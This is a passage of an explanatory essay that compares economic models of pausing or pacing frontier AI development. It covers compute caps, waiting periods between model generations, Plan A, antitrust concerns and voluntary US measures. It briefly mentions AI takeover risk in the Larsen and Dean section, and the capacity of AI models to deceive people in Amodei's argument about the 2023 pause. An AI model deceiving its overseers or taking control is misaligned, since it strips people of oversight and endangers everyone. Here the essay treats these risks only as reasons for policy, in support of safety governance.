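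Compute is much easier to observe than danger. Gan cites work showing that regulators can detect large amounts of compute and distinguish training from serving customers, although separating safety research from capability research remains difficult. The relative ease of observing compute is a strong practical argument for compute shares, even for someone who would prefer to limit danger directly.

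A company limited to using 7.7 percent of its compute for capability research could still speed up development by buying more chips. In Gan's model, doubling its compute would make development about 41 percent faster. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the amount of compute used for that research instead of the share.

Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rule, and represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline. Learn-then-replay uses all 12 months, so it leaves no slack if the rival catches up faster than expected. A real rival might also speed up in response, or slow down because it had fewer US advances to copy. The AI Futures Project thinks China might choose to regulate in the same way.

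### If the danger is lower than 75 percent

The scenario's inputs are judgments, and many people would put the risk at full speed far below 75 percent. Gan repeats the calculations with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and gets the same two productivity limits each time, 0.57 for any rule and 0.69 for learn-then-replay.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion to the danger. The final model still has to become 57 times safer, so the answer cannot change. Gan does not study what happens if a regulator instead keeps the original ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month per company. The last two columns below apply Gan's formulas to that case.

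| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Gan's ceiling per company per month | Minimum productivity for any rule, original ceiling | Minimum for learn-then-replay, original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.34% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

With the original ceiling, someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent can make both promises even if safety research is only a third as productive as Gan assumes. If the risk estimate is 5 percent, a company developing at full speed would already be under the ceiling at the fitted productivity, so the ceiling would not slow it.

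## What the models imply for policy, compared with build-or-ban framings

Each AI policy proposal sets some quantity that the models vary, so the models can help show what someone would have to believe for it to be the best choice.

The best-known proposals are close to a plain yes or no. In March 2023, an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that, by Bostrom's account, would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The US government has mostly resisted slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

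Other proposals fall between building and banning. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, asks for tools to control the speed of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan for slowing down. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes shifting resources out of automated AI research once that research crosses a danger threshold. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

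| Proposal | What it sets | Models that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | The length of one pause | Gan's value of a month |
| Worldwide ban | The launch date: never, or after a very long delay | Bostrom's stopping rule |
| No slowdown | Speed, at its maximum | Bostrom's stopping rule; Fudenberg and Koh's racing region |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet, but it would make speed easier to set | Fudenberg and Koh's monitoring lags |
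| Amodei's plan | Speed | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy |
| IFP's thresholds | The share of resources in risky research | Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit; Gan's compute model |
| *Plan A* | The launch date: 2040 | Bostrom's stopping rule; Gan's model of a US-China pause |

### When the simple answers are right

In Bostrom's timing model, a permanent ban is the best choice only if the risk is very high and safety research can never bring it down far enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is very high, but they also suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could eventually guide the world safely to superintelligence. In the model's terms, they expect almost no safety progress from today's researchers and much more from better ones. This supports a long delay with a condition for ending it, rather than a permanent ban.

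Amodei objects that nobody could have made good use of the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because the models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's formula, the value of a month's pause depends on how much useful safety knowledge the month produces, so if Amodei is right, a six-month pause would be worth much more now than in 2023. The earlier pause might still have given governments time to write rules, a benefit Gan's formula does not include.

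Full speed is the best choice for someone who thinks that the risk is already low, or that safety research is hardly reducing it and the benefits are worth the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, "low" means below 18.6 percent in Bostrom's simplest example, or below about 6 percent with the world's actual death rate. Companies ignore most of the harm to everyone else, so their willingness to go ahead is not a good enough reason for a government to let them set the pace.

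### What the graded proposals would do

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement mainly argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't recommend a speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, faster detection can make restraint easier, so better monitoring could help even before anyone agrees on a limit. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the statement but warned that pacing has to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

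Amodei's plan also begins with verification. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap, but starting with evaluators makes sense because every company would have a reason to cheat on a limit that nobody can check.

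IFP would leave the pace of AI progress alone until AI research became dangerously automated. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers or making AI safer. Even then, progress could be much faster than it is today. IFP has not said what the thresholds for acting should be, but thinks they could help people with different forecasts compromise.

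A threshold ties the decision to evidence rather than to a fixed date, as do the safety tests in Bostrom's last model. But IFP's two uses for the freed resources differ in how much they reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause is much safer if the freed compute goes to safety research than if it goes to customers.

*Plan A* names a date, which implies a wait of ten years. In Bostrom's simplest model, that wait is best if the risk of catastrophe in 2030 is about 53 percent and then falls by a tenth each year. With the actual death rate, it is best if the risk in 2030 is only about 17 percent. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support *Plan A* without thinking that catastrophe is likely.

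Some readers of *Plan A* wanted a stricter rule. One objected that limits on large data centers would not stop researchers from publishing an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed restricting the spread of research ideas. Another pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it secretly. Openness makes cheating easier to detect but helps the technology spread, and none of the pacing models includes this tradeoff. One of the scenario's writers accepted that a longer delay, which they call Plan S, might be better.

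### How much safety would the time buy?

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models during that model's first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the waits would add up to 84 days.

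Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, and that a cap limit capability research to 15 percent of that compute. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable, such as *Plan A*.

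The table below shows the share of the remaining danger that safety research would remove during each delay. One column uses the rate of 10 percent a year from Bostrom's main example, and the other uses Gan's rate of 8.3 percent a month.

| Proposal | Delay | Danger removed at 10% a year | Danger removed at 8.3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, six generations | 12 weeks | 2% | 21% |
| 2023 letter | 6 months | 5% | 40% |
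| 15% compute cap | 1 year | 10% | 64% |
| 60- to 90-day wait, six generations | 12 to 18 months | 10–14% | 64–78% |
| *Plan A* | 10 years | 65% | Nearly all |

The figures for the waiting periods are upper limits, because older models could still help with research during each wait. The table also leaves out the danger from existing systems during the wait. Even so, it shows that people who argue about how long to wait may really disagree about how productive safety research is, since a six-month pause at the faster rate removes more danger than an 18-month pause at the slower one.

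Häggström would rather Anthropic stopped altogether, whatever its competitors did. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. The models give mixed support to stopping alone. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one holds back, the others only partly follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that visibly stops can lead a willing rival to stop too. Neither model includes the effect on public opinion, which supporters of a unilateral stop also count on.

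### The case for clear lines

A yes-or-no rule has practical advantages that the models mostly leave out. Inspectors can tell whether a large data center is idle far more easily than they can tell what share of its work is capability research. But a government can also enforce a graded policy with a simple, clear rule, such as a required 60-day wait. The continuous models help it decide where to set the threshold.

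Clear lines are also attractive when society might not recover from the first serious accident. In that case, an adaptive speed limit can stay at zero while evidence comes in from safer sources, which amounts to a temporary ban with a built-in way to end it.

Another argument for a ban is that safety progress may be negligible. In Bostrom's model, even very slow progress makes it better to wait decades than to never build. This reply is weaker in practice, because a 58-year delay would need much the same treaty, inspectors and penalties as a permanent ban, and today's politicians would have to negotiate either one without knowing whether research will succeed.

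The most serious worry about graded rules is that companies will bargain them down. A regulator can shorten a 90-day wait to 80 days without appearing to abandon the rule, and then shorten it again. A ban leaves less room for small concessions, although an exemption for military research could still greatly weaken it.

Amodei's proposed law contains a partial answer, because it would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. If the agency could not shorten the period, companies would have less to gain by lobbying it, though they could still lobby Congress. Amodei also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Some restraints would then remain even if the federal rule were weakened. Under Koh and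 Sanguanmoo's speed limit, a regulator that wants what is best for society has no reason to change course partway through, but their result gives no protection against a regulator that companies have captured.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, apart from delaying the benefits of AI. They fall into six groups:

- Poor timing. A pause that comes too early looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later. If nobody heeds a warning and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave it.
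- Poor rules. Regulation may add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks.
- Evasion and rivalry. Development may move to less careful countries, or into military programs if national security is exempt. Countries may cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating, and a campaign may make AI look so strategically important that they compete harder.
- Political damage. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, enforcement could require a powerful surveillance state, and some campaigners could become violent. AI companies might also unite to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers.
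- Technical side effects. The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends.
- Permanence. A short pause could harden into a ban that nobody ever lifts.

The models can test only a few of these concerns. Gan finds that an early pause can still be beneficial if development speeds up afterward, but that this speed-up can make a late pause harmful. Fudenberg and Koh's results on delayed detection support the worry about cheating. None of the models covers radicalization or a slide toward authoritarian government. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of the 14 concerns, and he accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause could help by attracting money to safety research. His list can therefore help in designing a pause, but it cannot show that pausing is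 a mistake overall.

The danger of a pause also depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favors the leading developer using its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and is more likely to become permanent if it results from a popular movement against AI. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would limit evasion, but would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban outlived its purpose. He suggests a possible compromise in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

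A pause could become permanent through ordinary procrastination. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Each new group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer another decade of safety work. A rule that states in advance what evidence would end the pause makes this less likely, although leaders could still change the rule.

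### Who gains from a slower race?

Some critics suspect that safety rules mainly protect the companies that propose them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this charge against an earlier proposal by Amodei, which would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. The article compares the proposal to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

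Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. If every company has to develop at the same speed, the leader keeps its lead. If the rule limits how far capability can exceed what is safe, companies below the limit can catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Expensive tests are hardest on small companies, while Amodei's waiting period would mainly restrict companies with the most capable models. IFP would avoid rules that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few firms. The racing models assume a fixed number of developers, so they cannot show how many new companies a rule would keep out.

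Agreements between companies also raise an antitrust problem. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

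Fudenberg and Koh's model helps explain why this is difficult. When racing and pacing are both stable, a public promise to slow down if others do could change the outcome without a contract. Both firms also earn more by pacing, which is what a court would look for in a cartel. The model leaves out customers, who would lose if better products arrived later but gain if a disaster were avoided.

An article in Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI labs from cooperating on safety, and suggests that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid much of the problem, because companies would obey a rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves.

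### What governments and companies have adopted

The main US measures so far are voluntary. In August 2026, leading AI companies and the government agreed on a framework for federal review of the most capable models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were not public. A one-page White House accord followed in September, which President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

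Trump also supports building data centers quickly and plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), though Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

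Anthropic has gone further on its own. It has adopted the 14-day wait, begun working with embedded evaluators and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its next model will arrive about six weeks late, and more than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). A six-week delay would remove about 1 percent of the remaining danger at Bostrom's rate of safety progress and 11 percent at Gan's. The extra staff could matter more than the delay if they speed up safety progress and stay on safety work after January.
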